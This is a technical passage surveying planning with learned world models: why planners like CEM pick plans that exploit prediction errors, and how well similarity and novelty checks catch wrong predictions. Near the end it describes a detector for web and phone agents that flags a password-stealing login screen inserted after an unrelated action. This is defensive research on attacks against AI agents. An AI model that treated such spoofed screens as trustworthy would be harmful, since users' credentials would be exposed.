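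The type of failure depends on the predictor's accuracy as well as the environment. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and the planner unchanged but made the predictor less accurate by storing its weights with fewer bits. At full precision, 22% of DINO-WM's failures on 32 development tasks were scoring failures. The share rose to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. For JEPA-WM, scoring failures became the majority only at 4 bits and below. Longer plans had a similar effect on DINO-WM. When the goal was twice as far away, 13 of its 25 failures were scoring failures, compared with 1 of JEPA-WM's 19.

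### What happens when the search gets larger

Jia and colleagues also ran CEM with 1,200 samples per round instead of 300. This table gives the median cost of the lowest-cost candidate in the last round.

| Environment and model | Predicted cost | Real-outcome cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0.067 → 0.059 | 0.170 → 0.126 | 62 → 70 of 96 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.081 → 0.072 | 0.112 → 0.109 | 68 → 70 of 96 |
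| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 0.317 → 0.308 | 0.628 → 0.667 | 45 → 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 0.345 → 0.335 | 0.664 → 0.664 | 27 → 34 of 112 |

The predicted cost fell in every row, but the real-outcome cost did not fall on Metaworld. For DINO-WM, tasks with larger improvements in predicted cost also tended to have larger real improvements on PushT (a rank correlation of 0.51), but not on Metaworld (−0.10). For JEPA-WM, the difference between the two environments was not statistically reliable, and the rise from 27 to 34 solved tasks could be due to chance. The extra search was therefore wasted on Metaworld, but these results do not show that it made plans worse.

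Searching less did not fix the problem. With 30 samples per round instead of 300, DINO-WM solved 9 of 28 Metaworld development tasks instead of 13, and all its failures were still scoring failures. Even 450 candidates in total were enough for CEM to find plans that scored at least as well as the known solution.

A larger CEM run changes both how many plans the model compares and where they come from. To vary only the number, Jia and colleagues had DINO-WM choose from random subsets of 30 demonstration windows per task on 168 new Metaworld tasks. They had already executed all of the windows. This setup is closer to the fixed list that the formula assumes.

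| Windows to choose from | Solved by the model's choice | Solved by the choice with the lowest real-outcome cost | At least one window works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 54% | 68% | 77% |
| 30 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

A larger set of windows nearly always included a solution, but the model rarely benefited. In the third of tasks where the model ranked the windows worst, its success rate fell from 42% with one window to 32% with 30. In the third where it ranked them best, the rate rose from 47% to 63%. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, but the pattern agrees with the calculation above, in which extra candidates help or harm depending on the size of the errors.

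A larger search can also raise success when the final ranking is poor. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed CEM's candidates for DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. On Push-T with JEPA-WM, single plans succeeded in 12.5% of episodes after a search of 320 candidates and in 67.4% after 9,000. After the larger search, the top-ranked candidate from the last round succeeded 66.7% of the time, the same rate as a random pick from that round. By then, CEM had concentrated its samples on similar plans, and the score barely distinguished the best one from the rest.

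Zhang and Li also found failures in which the search produced a good plan but the score ranked a bad one above it. With the small search on PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze, the last round contained a successful plan in 130 of 144 episodes, but the top-ranked plan succeeded in only 81. Wrong predictions were the main cause, since scoring the real final images instead of the predicted ones removed most of the ranking error. The same change removed very little of the error on Push-T. There, the distance to the goal was a poor guide to which of the similar final plans would succeed, so even a perfect world model would not have ranked them much better.

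### Averaging demonstrations without the model

If the model's ranking is the problem on Metaworld, a planner might do better without that ranking. Jia and colleagues tested this with a retrieval method called DemoProp. Its index for Metaworld holds 441,000 windows from demonstrations of 42 tasks. For a new task, DemoProp looks up the 30 windows that best match the starting hand position and gripper opening, and the change in both needed to reach the goal. One version then averages their action sequences step by step and executes the result without using the world model.

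The researchers chose this version using one set of tasks and tested it on 168 new ones. They also gave the same 30 windows to planners that did use the model.

| How the planner used the 30 windows | Solved with DINO-WM | Solved with JEPA-WM |
|---|---|---|
| Executed the one with the lowest predicted cost | 84 | 87 |
| Started CEM from them | 92 | 89 |
| Averaged them, without the model | 127 | 127 |
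| Executed the one with the lowest real-outcome cost | 134 | 135 |

The fourth method is only a benchmark, because a planner would have to carry out all 30 windows to get their real outcomes. In 159 tasks, at least one window worked, so retrieval usually found a solution, but the model often failed to pick it.

Averaging works because it cancels differences between the windows without having to judge them. Suppose that each window misses a working plan by an offset b, which all the windows share, plus a random deviation with variance s². If the real cost is the squared distance from the working plan, the expected costs are

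one window picked at random: b² + s²

average of K windows: b² + s²/K

With b = 1, s = 3 and K = 30, averaging lowers the expected cost from 10 to 1.3. An accurate model could do better by choosing a window whose deviation cancels the offset. But if the model's errors are much larger than the real differences between windows, its choice is little better than random.

The results fit this account. In the third of cases where the model ranked the windows worst, its choice solved 42 of 112 tasks and the average solved 86. In the third where it ranked them best, the gap was smaller: its choice solved 66 and the average solved 80.

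Averaging good plans can produce a bad one. In Wall, the demonstrations pass through the door at different times, so their average tends to miss it. Averaging solved 3 of 64 Wall tasks, while CEM with a warm start solved 59. On PushT, averaging blurred the contact between the pusher and the block. It solved 44 of 96 tasks, while the warm start with DINO-WM solved 80.

The method also depends on knowing where the hand should end up. Without that information in the lookup, averaging solved 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks instead of 127. The comparison with the model's choice is still fair because both used the same windows. Averaging also solved more tasks when only the object's final position counted, with 138 against 108 for DINO-WM and 107 for JEPA-WM. A simple policy that Jia and colleagues trained on the same demonstrations, also without a world model, solved 128 tasks under the original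 criterion.

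## What does a similarity check establish, and what does it leave untested?

A planner can keep the model's ranking and try to remove wrong predictions before ranking, usually with a similarity check. Passing the check shows that a predicted state resembles a real one, but not that the agent can reach it or that the planned actions lead to it.

### How the check works

In its simplest form, the check encodes a set R of reference states and accepts a prediction ẑ if the nearest reference lies within a tolerance ε:

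min ‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ ε, over all z in R

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes the version that Tian and colleagues later applied to world models. The method was designed to recognize images unlike a classifier's training data. It scales every encoding to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th nearest reference instead of the nearest. A larger k prevents a single odd training image from making a strange prediction look normal. The method doesn't assume that the encodings follow a Gaussian distribution, and the paper's tests showed that they don't.

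The user still has to choose ε. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a simple recipe:

1. Encode n reference states and scale each encoding to length 1.
2. For each one, compute the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an error rate α and use the distance at position n(1 − α) as ε.

With 10,000 reference states and α = 0.05, ε is the 9,500th distance in the list, and the check rejects about 5% of states like those in the reference set. The recipe uses only real states, so it controls how often the check rejects a normal state but not how often it accepts a wrong one. Measuring the false-acceptance rate requires running the check on wrong predictions.

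The check scales vectors before comparing them, which discards their length. A prediction that points in the same direction as a real encoding but is twice as long therefore has a distance of zero from it, although the planner's cost, which uses unscaled vectors, may be very different for the two. False rejections also accumulate over a plan. If the check accepts each correct intermediate state with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then a plan with four correct intermediate states has all four accepted with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A planner that requires every state to pass would reject almost one in five such plans.

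### Similar to what?

Similarity checks most often compare predicted states with the training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added such a check to DINO-WM's planning loop. Their detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training data and tends to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. It steers the planner away from action sequences whose predictions leave the training distribution. They report better data efficiency than earlier methods in simulated robot tasks. This is plausible because a model is usually more accurate near its training data, but the detector cannot confirm that any particular predicted outcome is correct.

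A similarity check can also use the goal as its reference, as CEM's cost function already does. But CEM selects plans for their low cost, so a small distance to the goal is not independent evidence that the chosen plan works.

The outcome of the particular action is a more informative reference. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) compares a world model's latent prediction made with the latest camera image against one made without it. Normally, the prediction with the image should be closer to the current prediction without it than to one made without it at the start of the episode. When the prediction from the start is closer, the method reports that the environment has changed. Users don't have to set a threshold, but the agent has to act before it can obtain the image. Before acting, a planner can only compare one prediction with another, as Song and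 Cai's consistency gate does, and both may be wrong in the same way.

*CLAW* (2026) applies similarity to actions instead of states. Its world model takes latent actions, codes that another network infers from recorded observations. CEM may sample codes unlike any in the training data, so CLAW replaces each sampled code with its nearest neighbour in a reference set before running the world model. This prevents the planner from exploiting the model's behaviour on meaningless codes. However, an action that appears in the training data may never have been taken in a state like the current one. For example, a robot's training data may contain thousands of steps forward but none in front of a closed door.

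### Same state, same verdict

A similarity check that uses only the predicted state and a fixed reference set cannot test whether the agent can reach that state from its current one. In Zhao and colleagues' grid world, an agent with empty hands may be able to reach a state where it holds the shield and the sword is still on its square, but an agent already holding the sword cannot. The check gets the same input in both cases and returns the same result, so it is wrong in one of them. Changing the threshold ε cannot fix this, because both results change together.

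If the model predicts the same final state for two plans with different actions, but only one of them really leads there, any similarity check that scores only the predicted state will accept both or reject both.

Suppose a balanced test includes every predicted state twice, once where it is correct and once where it is unreachable or mispredicted. The correct and wrong cases then have identical scores, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever encoder or distance the check uses. In ordinary data, the check may do better, because wrong predictions may tend to look unusual. But that tendency may not hold for plans found by search. In tests by Tian and colleagues, the predicted end states of failing plans were about as close to the training data as real images were.

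A check can only detect a fault if its input contains the facts that decide it:

| Input to the check | Impossible states | Unreachable states | Mispredicted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted state | Detectable | Not detectable as such | Not detectable as such |
| Starting state and predicted state | Detectable | Detectable | Not detectable as such |
| Starting state, actions and predicted state | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |

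Calling an error "detectable" means only that the information needed to detect it is available. A check that is given the starting state still needs the rule that an agent cannot drop its sword, and distance alone does not supply that rule. A check on the whole predicted path still needs the actions, because a path in which the agent moves one square to the right is correct if the action was "right" and mispredicted if it was "left".

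### An impossible cube that looks almost solved

Impossible states are the only fault that a check could detect from the predicted state alone. It would detect all of them if they were always farther from real states than correct predictions are, but on a Rubik's cube, an impossible state can be as close to a real state as a correct prediction is.

Flipping one edge piece in place on a solved cube swaps its two stickers, so the result still matches the solved cube on 52 of 54 stickers, or 96%. A quarter turn of one face leaves the colour pattern on that face the same but changes all 12 stickers around its sides, so the match is 42 of 54, or 78%. The flipped edge therefore scores higher on sticker similarity than the legal move.

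No sequence of legal turns can produce the flipped edge. A quarter turn moves eight of the 24 stickers on the edge pieces, in two cycles of four. Each cycle is equivalent to three swaps, so a quarter turn is equivalent to six, and any sequence of turns is equivalent to an even number. Flipping one edge swaps only its two stickers, and a single swap is odd. Every edge piece has its own pair of colours, so no legal arrangement can look the same as the flipped one.

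Other changes to a solved cube show that a different threshold would not help:

| Change | Stickers changed | Match | Can legal turns produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge flipped | 2 | 96% | No |
| One corner twisted | 3 | 94% | No |
| Three edges of one face moved in a cycle | 3 | 94% | Yes, with several turns |
| Two edges flipped | 4 | 93% | Yes, with several turns |
| One quarter turn | 12 | 78% | Yes, with one turn |

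If the solved cube is the reference, any threshold that accepts a quarter turn also accepts the flipped edge. The twisted corner and the cycle of three edges have the same score, although only the cycle is possible. A learned encoder might measure distance differently from a sticker count, but if its training images show only legal cubes, training doesn't force it to place a flipped edge far from a solved cube.

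Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, note that in problems like this one, a small variation can make a state invalid, whereas many visual tasks tolerate small errors. In their planner for the cube, one network proposes up to three states that should lie four moves ahead. A second network then tries to reach each proposal within seven moves, and the planner computes the result of each move from the cube's rules. It keeps a subgoal only if the moves reproduce it exactly, not if the result is merely similar, so a cube with one flipped edge can never pass. The test may reject a reachable state if the second network fails to find a path to it. It also depends on exact rules, which a planner with a learned world model doesn't have.

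### When distance does give a guarantee

Distance can limit the prediction error if the check measures it on what goes into the model instead of what comes out. Let f(z, a) be the state that action a really produces from state z. Suppose the training data contains a pair (z̄, ā) within distance d of (z, a), and that the model's error on that pair is at most e. The prediction error then has three parts:

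‖f(z, a) − pred(z, a)‖ ≤ ‖f(z, a) − f(z̄, ā)‖ + ‖f(z̄, ā) − pred(z̄, ā)‖ + ‖pred(z̄, ā) − pred(z, a)‖

If L_true and L_model are the Lipschitz constants of the environment and the model, this gives

‖f(z, a) − pred(z, a)‖ ≤ e + (L_true + L_model)·d

With e = 0.01, both constants at 1.2 and d = 0.05, the error is at most 0.13. This check uses the action, unlike the ordinary one. It also requires knowing that the environment responds smoothly and how smoothly it responds, neither of which any nearest-neighbour search can establish.

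Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, built a planner around a tighter version of this bound, which replaces L_true + L_model with L_err, the Lipschitz constant of the error itself. For their simulated quadrotor, L_true and L_model are each at least 1 because the next position is the current one plus a small change, so their sum is at least 2. They estimated L_err at about 0.22.

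Their planner trusts the model only within a radius r of the training pairs. Inside that region, the error is at most

b = L_err·r + e

The planner accepts a step only if its state and action lie within r − b of a training pair. The margin b keeps the real system inside the trusted region even when the model's error reaches its bound. This works only if b is smaller than r. If L_err = 0.2 and e = 0.1, r must be above 0.125. If L_err is 1 or more, b grows at least as fast as r, so no radius is large enough and the algorithm reports failure.

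Knuth and colleagues also had to stop errors from building up along the plan. At each step, their controller uses the system's actual state to compute the action that should bring it to the next planned state. The planner accepts a step only if such an action is guaranteed to exist. The real system then stays within b of the plan, however long the plan is, whereas the error in an uncorrected rollout can keep growing.

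The researchers estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling many pairs of points, recording the steepest slopes and extrapolating to a likely maximum. They chose a confidence level of 97.5% for each of three constants, so the whole guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.975³, or about 93%. Strictly, that figure applies only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

This table compares the paper's planner with one that used a learned model but skipped the distance and correction tests. It gives the largest gap between planned and actual states in any run, with the controller correcting both planners' errors.

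| Simulated system | Runs | Guaranteed limit | Largest gap, trusted region | Largest gap, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153 |
| Robot arm with seven joints | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

Staying near the training data was not enough. When Knuth and colleagues executed the plans for the two-dimensional system without corrections, the average largest gap was 12.8 for the trusted-region planner and 10.4 for the unrestricted one. Small errors carried the system out of the trusted region, where the bound no longer applied. The quadrotor did much better without corrections, with average gaps of 0.02 and 4.3 respectively.

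The guarantee also applies only to deterministic systems with at least as many independent controls as state variables. A robot that pushes three boxes around a table does not qualify, because the state includes the positions of the boxes and the robot controls only its own movement. In the three test systems, the planner received exact states, not camera images.

### Why the guarantee fails at doors and contacts

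Suppose two agents in the Wall task start 0.01 apart at the edge of the door, make the same move, and end up 1 unit apart on opposite sides of the wall. L_true is then at least 1/0.01 = 100. Even if a training pair lies only 0.01 away, the term L_true·d is at least 1, so the bound cannot rule out a prediction that puts the agent in the wrong room.

Collecting more data does not solve this if the edge is perfectly sharp, because even a very close training pair may lie on the other side and have the other outcome. L_true is infinite across such an edge, so the bound gives no information. A planner like Knuth and colleagues' could still work away from the edge, but every solution to the Wall task has to go through the door. If L_true is estimated from samples and no two sampled points lie close together on opposite sides of the edge, the estimate will be too low and the guarantee will be false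 near the edge.

Tasks that involve contact also require precision. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, study robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements. In their example of grasping a mug, seven numbers describe an action, but the ideal grasps form a two-dimensional surface. Valid actions lie within a small tolerance δ of that surface, so their volume is roughly proportional to δ⁵. A similarity check with a tolerance of 2δ would accept a region 2⁵ = 32 times as large. If the accepted proposals are spread evenly over that region, at most about 3% of them are valid.

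### What happens when the planner keeps proposing

Even a check with a low error rate can let through many wrong plans if most proposals are wrong. Suppose that 90% of proposals are wrong and that the check accepts 5% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 45 wrong plans and 95 right ones. The share of accepted plans that are wrong is

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

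If only half the proposals were wrong, the same check would give 5%.

Now let the planner keep drawing independent proposals and carry out the first one that passes:

| Proposals allowed | Carries out a right plan | Carries out a wrong plan | Finds nothing acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.5% | 86% |
| 10 | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| 30 | 67% | 32% | 1% |

More attempts make the planner more likely to find a working plan, but they also make it more likely to act on a wrong one. Soh and Lim prove a general limit on that risk. Let φ be the highest probability with which the check accepts any wrong plan, q the number of proposals allowed and ρⱼ the probability that proposal j is right. Then

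P(wrong plan) ≤ φ · Σ P(planner reaches proposal j)·(1 − ρⱼ) ≤ q·φ

The sum runs over the q proposals. In the example, the simpler limit q·φ is 50% for ten proposals, twice the actual risk of 25%. For 30 proposals, the limit exceeds 100% and so gives no information.

Soh and Lim combine this with a second limit, on the chance that the planner finds no plan. Suppose a user wants the risk of a wrong plan and the risk of no plan each to be at most 10%. With the numbers above, their formulas require at least 24 proposals to find a plan but allow at most 2 before the risk of a wrong one may be too high, so no number of proposals satisfies both. For the formulas to allow 24 proposals, the check would have to accept no more than about 0.46% of wrong plans. The formulas are cautious, though, and a direct calculation shows that about 1.2% would be low enough.

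The result depends on φ holding for every wrong plan. A similarity check doesn't meet that condition, because it accepts a wrong plan every time if the plan leads to a realistic prediction, so φ is 1 for that plan. A 5% false-acceptance rate measured on random proposals means only that 5% of the wrong plans among those proposals pass. CEM does not propose plans at random, and if its cost rewards similarity to the training data, it will search for plans that pass. The share of wrong plans among its final candidates could be much higher than 32%.

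Longer plans make the starting odds worse. Suppose that each step of a proposal is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the check has the same error rates for whole plans as before:

| Steps in the plan | Proposals that are right | Accepted plans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 9% |
| 25 | 7% | 40% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 91% |

Soh and Lim show that, when the odds fall like this, a planner that only accepts or rejects complete proposals needs exponentially more attempts as plans get longer. They recommend testing partial plans, so that one early rejection removes every plan that begins the same way. If 10% of proposals are right and an early test removes half of the wrong ones without losing any right ones, the share of right proposals rises to 10/55, or 18%. A second test that does the same to the remaining proposals raises it to 31%.

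This is a good reason to check intermediate states as well as the end of a plan. A similarity check would reject some correct plans, but if it rejected 5% of them at each test, the final share would still be about 29%. The larger difficulty is that the second test has to remove wrong plans that passed the first. Repeating the same similarity check on the same states would remove none of them, and applying it to later states helps only if the wrong plans eventually look unusual.

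## How well do similarity checks do when measured?

Tian and colleagues executed plans that CEM had found on published world models. They tested whether the failed plans were unusual enough for a similarity score to separate them from the successful ones.

### Plans that get worse during the search

Most evaluations execute only CEM's final plan. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after each of the 30 rounds, always from the same starting state and without replanning. They used DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and LeWM on 200 problems each from Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and TwoRoom, which has a door between two rooms like Wall.

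On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling over all 30 rounds. In a search of 60 rounds, the success rate fell to 28%.

| Task | Best success after any one round | Success after 30 rounds | Problems solved after at least one round | Of these, failed by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 122 of 148 | 64 (52%) |
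| Cube | 68% | 64% | 152 of 200 | 25 (16%) |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 165 of 200 | 12 (7%) |

The last column looks worse than the others partly because a problem counts as solved there if any of the 30 plans worked, even by luck. By this measure CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems, although no single round solved more than 56%. The fall from 56% to 39% is a more cautious estimate of the damage.

To find the cause, the researchers executed 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and compared their predicted and real costs. In round 10, the real difference in cost between two candidates was, on average, 85% of the predicted difference. In round 20, it was only 44%, so by then CEM was choosing candidates mainly based on the model's errors.

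Jia and colleagues had attributed 19 of CEM's 25 failures on Wall to the search, because a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than any of CEM's candidates. In all 61 Wall problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a failing CEM plan with an earlier, successful one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. Both findings can be true, because the model may rank the scripted path first and still rank a failing candidate above a working one.

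Many planners do not have this problem. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between zero and 68% of the problems the planner had solved, and in six combinations it failed on 8% or less. CEM with DINO-WM had no such failures on PushT or PointMaze. Replanning also hides much of the damage. The published Wall protocol stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and CEM reached 88% success there with its second plan.

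### Scores for failed and successful plans

To test detection, Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved after some round and collected the plans from every later round. They then computed the AUROC of several scores for separating the plans that still worked from those that had begun to fail.

| Score | Computed from | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | Prediction | 0.51 | 0.55 |
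| Nearest-neighbour distance | Last predicted state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best other novelty score | Prediction | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | Actions | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | Actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did slightly worse than chance on both tasks. The predicted cost did little better, much as on Metaworld. All but one of the failing plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image is. A threshold loose enough to accept real images would therefore have accepted nearly all the failures.

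The 0.63 for other novelty scores may overstate how well they work, since it is the highest of several results. Small differences in the table also mean little, because plans from successive rounds on one problem resemble each other and only 25 Cube problems ended in a failure of this kind.

The action scores did best on Wall because failing plans there used actions outside the range of the training data. Clipping every sampled action to that range raised final success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but lowered it from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom. Only 3% of the actions on Cube were out of range before clipping, so the failing plans there mostly combined in-range actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

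### Why the last predicted state looks normal

CEM's own cost function goes a long way towards explaining the 0.47 and 0.46. Let d(z) be the distance from a latent state z to its nearest neighbour in the training data. Moving from one latent state to another cannot change d by more than the distance between them, so

|d(ẑ_H) − d(z_g)| ≤ ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖ = √C

where C is the predicted cost. If C is 0.01, the last predicted state and the goal have nearest-neighbour distances within 0.1 of each other. CEM lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks. After such a search, the nearest-neighbour distance of the last state depends mainly on how unusual the goal image is, and the goal is the same whether the plan works or not.

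The cost ignores the intermediate states, so nothing pulls them towards a real image in this way. A wrong intermediate state may therefore look stranger than a wrong final state, and a nearest-neighbour check might do better there. It might not do better if the model moves the agent through the wall between two predictions, because one predicted state would show the agent in the first room and the next would show it in the second, and both are ordinary states. Tian and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour score only to the last predicted state, so their results are indirect evidence about intermediate ones.

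### The labelling error behind the Wall failures

DINO-WM's training data for Wall records the agent's position both in images and as stored coordinates, and the two disagree. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the coordinates. The model learned both rates with a normal validation loss, so its predicted coordinates change by only half as much as the agent's actual position. A plan that relies on the coordinates to move the agent 10 units will move it 20 in the simulator.

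When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected coordinates, CEM's final success rate rose from 39% to 82%, and the share of solved problems it later lost fell from 52% to 5%. Extra training does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the original labels reached only 42% on a smaller set of 50 problems. Their own repair, which works from the planned actions, reached 76% without corrected labels.

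A similarity check that uses this data as its reference has no way to expose the error, because the reference contains the same error.

The labelling error also limits how far the Wall results apply to other tasks. Wall accounts for four of the seven combinations with heavy losses. The other three use LeWM on Cube or Reacher, a jointed-arm task. Cube has no known labelling error, so its results better indicate what happens with sound data. CEM lost far fewer solved problems on Cube than on Wall, but nearest-neighbour distance was no better at finding the failures.

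### Latent distance and physical distance

Similarity checks also rely on larger physical errors producing larger latent distances. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this for LeWM on PushT by re-rendering 4,000 scenes with one object moved and recording how far the latent state shifted. For comparison, the median distance between unrelated scenes was 19.7.

| Block moved by | Latent distance | Share of the distance between unrelated scenes |
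|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.82 | 4% |
| 16 pixels | about 11.6 | 59% |
| 32 pixels | about 17.3 | 88% |

In images 224 pixels wide, latent distance grows quickly for differences of up to about 16 pixels, then more slowly, and flattens out after 32. The rank correlation between latent and physical distance was 0.41 among the closest 5% of scene pairs and 0.11 among the rest.

This ceiling has little effect on a strict check of the block's position, because a block 50 pixels out of place is still far beyond a tight threshold. It is a bigger problem when a planner has to rank two poor predictions, since a block 50 pixels from its goal scores about as badly as one 100 pixels away.

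Intermediate states are also harder to check because of the agent's position. Moving the agent by one pixel shifts the latent state by only 0.28, about a third as much as moving the block by one pixel. PushT allows the block to be up to 20 units, or about 9 pixels, from its goal. A check that allows the same error needs a tolerance of about 7.2. If latent shifts are roughly proportional to distance moved, that tolerance also accepts an agent 26 pixels out of place. This may not matter at the end of a plan, because success depends on the block, but in the middle of a plan an error of 26 pixels can determine whether the agent touches the block.

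### A remembered pickup that did not carry over

Similarity can also mislead a world model during prediction. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, in which a language model predicts the text an environment will return after an action. Before each prediction, the system looks up the five past actions worded most like the current one and shows the model what happened after them. It measures similarity with the Jaccard score, as Song and Cai's consistency gate does, but applies it to the words of the two actions.

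In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent had to put two soap bottles in a cart. It tried to "take soapbottle 2 from garbagecan 1". The model predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but the environment returned "Nothing happens."

The closest match in memory was "take soapbottle 1 from shelf 1", which had worked. The two commands contain seven distinct words and numbers and share four of them, for a Jaccard score of 4/7, or 0.57. The next closest match, "go to garbagecan 1", scores only 0.25 and had led to an observation that soap bottle 2 was at the garbage can. None of the five memories was a failed pickup.

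Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to a detailed precondition that the similar memories did not show. For example, the agent may still have been holding the first bottle. The command would be worded the same either way, so a lookup based on wording could not tell the two situations apart.

The paper gives a similar case from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The model predicted that a command would connect a wire to a light bulb, but the simulator did not recognize the command. The model predicted success even though three of the five retrieved memories were connection commands that the simulator had rejected for being too vague.

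These two failures were hand-picked, and retrieval helped greatly on average. For Gemma-4-26B, one of the language models tested, adding the memory of past actions raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the real text from 4% to 47% in ALFWorld and from under 1% to 35% in ScienceWorld. Similar cases are a good source of predictions, but a check that accepts a prediction because the same thing happened after a similar action would also have accepted the failed soap bottle prediction.

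### Where nearest-neighbour distance worked

Nearest-neighbour distance did much better at detecting images from the wrong environment. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) set out to reproduce LeWM's results on TwoRoom. To save computing time, Singh first tested the trained models in a 32 × 32-pixel copy of the environment. The copy had the same rooms, wall and agent, but its border was slightly different and its door was narrower and higher. In this copy, planning did worse than random actions.

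The encoder passed a standard test in which a simple model could still predict the agent's position from the latent states almost perfectly, but that test used images from the real environment. Singh then encoded images from the copy and measured the distance from each one to the nearest training image. The median was 61.03, while the typical distance between neighbouring training images was 2.43. For images from the real environment, the median was 0.01.

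A single measurement exposed the problem, but by then the planning results from three training runs were worthless. Singh's code now runs the check before every evaluation and does not report a success rate if the distance exceeds 1.0.

The same check later missed a fault in an evaluation. While testing the published LeWM weights, Singh supplied the actions at the wrong scale and measured a success rate of 46%, compared with 84% at the correct scale. The images came from the real environment, so their distance to the training data was small. The failures revealed the mistake, because 22 of the 27 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they had started. One would expect this overshooting from a model that underestimates how far an action moves the agent, an error also found in DINO-WM's Wall model.

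Both tests used rendered images, not predicted states. A predicted state as far from the training data as the 32-pixel copy would be easy to catch, but the failing plans on Wall and Cube did not end in such states.

Distance can also be large when nothing relevant to the task has changed. On Reacher, Bhosikar and colleagues found that redrawing a scene with its checkered floor slightly shifted moved the latent state farther than a real arm movement of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) did. A similarity check might therefore reject an image in which the arm is in the right place. That rejection would still have some use, because the planner was also sensitive to the floor. Success fell from 56% to between 27% and 30% when the redrawn scene was used as the goal image.

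### Penalizing unfamiliar states during the search

A score that cannot identify failed plans afterwards may still improve the search. Jing and Boularias add their novelty score to CEM's cost:

C + w · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)

Here rₜ is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the predicted state ẑₜ, and w is the weight of the penalty. The sum includes every intermediate state, so a plan that passes through unfamiliar states receives a larger penalty even if it appears to end at the goal.

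They tested the method on simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes loose grains, pushes a rope or moves a cloth. The training sets were deliberately small, with 100 recorded sequences of random actions for the grains and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. They scored each result by the average Chamfer distance between the final and goal arrangements. This distance measures how far each particle is from the nearest particle in the other arrangement. The table gives the change in that distance compared with DINO-WM alone, so a negative number is an improvement.

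| Penalty weight w | Grains | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

Jing and Boularias report the largest reduction for each task as their main result. Because they chose the best weight from the same table, these gains probably look somewhat larger than they are. Each figure averages only five scenes, which may explain why the cloth results rise and fall as the weight increases. Even so, 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty did better than DINO-WM alone, and a single weight of 0.25 improved results on all three tasks.

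These gains are compatible with the poor AUROCs on Wall and Cube. Tian and colleagues scored plans that CEM had already selected because they looked successful, whereas the penalty applies to all candidates starting in the first round, when many still lead to unfamiliar states. The causes of failure may also differ. With only 100 training sequences, a planner can easily reach states outside the data, which a novelty penalty discourages, but on Wall the training data itself was wrong.

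The experiment measured where the objects ended up, but not whether the penalty fell on wrong states. Jing and Boularias also say that their predicted images were closer to the real ones with the penalty on, but they don't report how many wrong states it caught or missed. They acknowledge that the penalty also discourages plans through states that are unfamiliar but correct.

### Comparing the outcome with the prediction

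The most accurate check in these studies uses a different reference, the outcome that a world model predicts for the agent's action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it for agents that operate phone and web interfaces, in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*. A login screen is normal after the agent taps "Sign in", but the same screen may be an attempt to steal a password if it appears after the agent taps "View order".

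Their world model, LGWM, takes the current screen and an action and predicts the encoding of the next screen. After the agent has acted, the check encodes the real screen and computes

1 − cos(ẑ, z)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the prediction ẑ and the real encoding z. A high score means that the outcome was unexpected. The researchers trained LGWM on about 1.8 million recorded steps, with no labelled attacks.

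The test used 222 cases in which the same screen asking for login details appeared twice, once after the action that had led to it and once after an unrelated action, where the researchers had inserted it. Any check that sees only the resulting screen therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as in the balanced test from the previous section.

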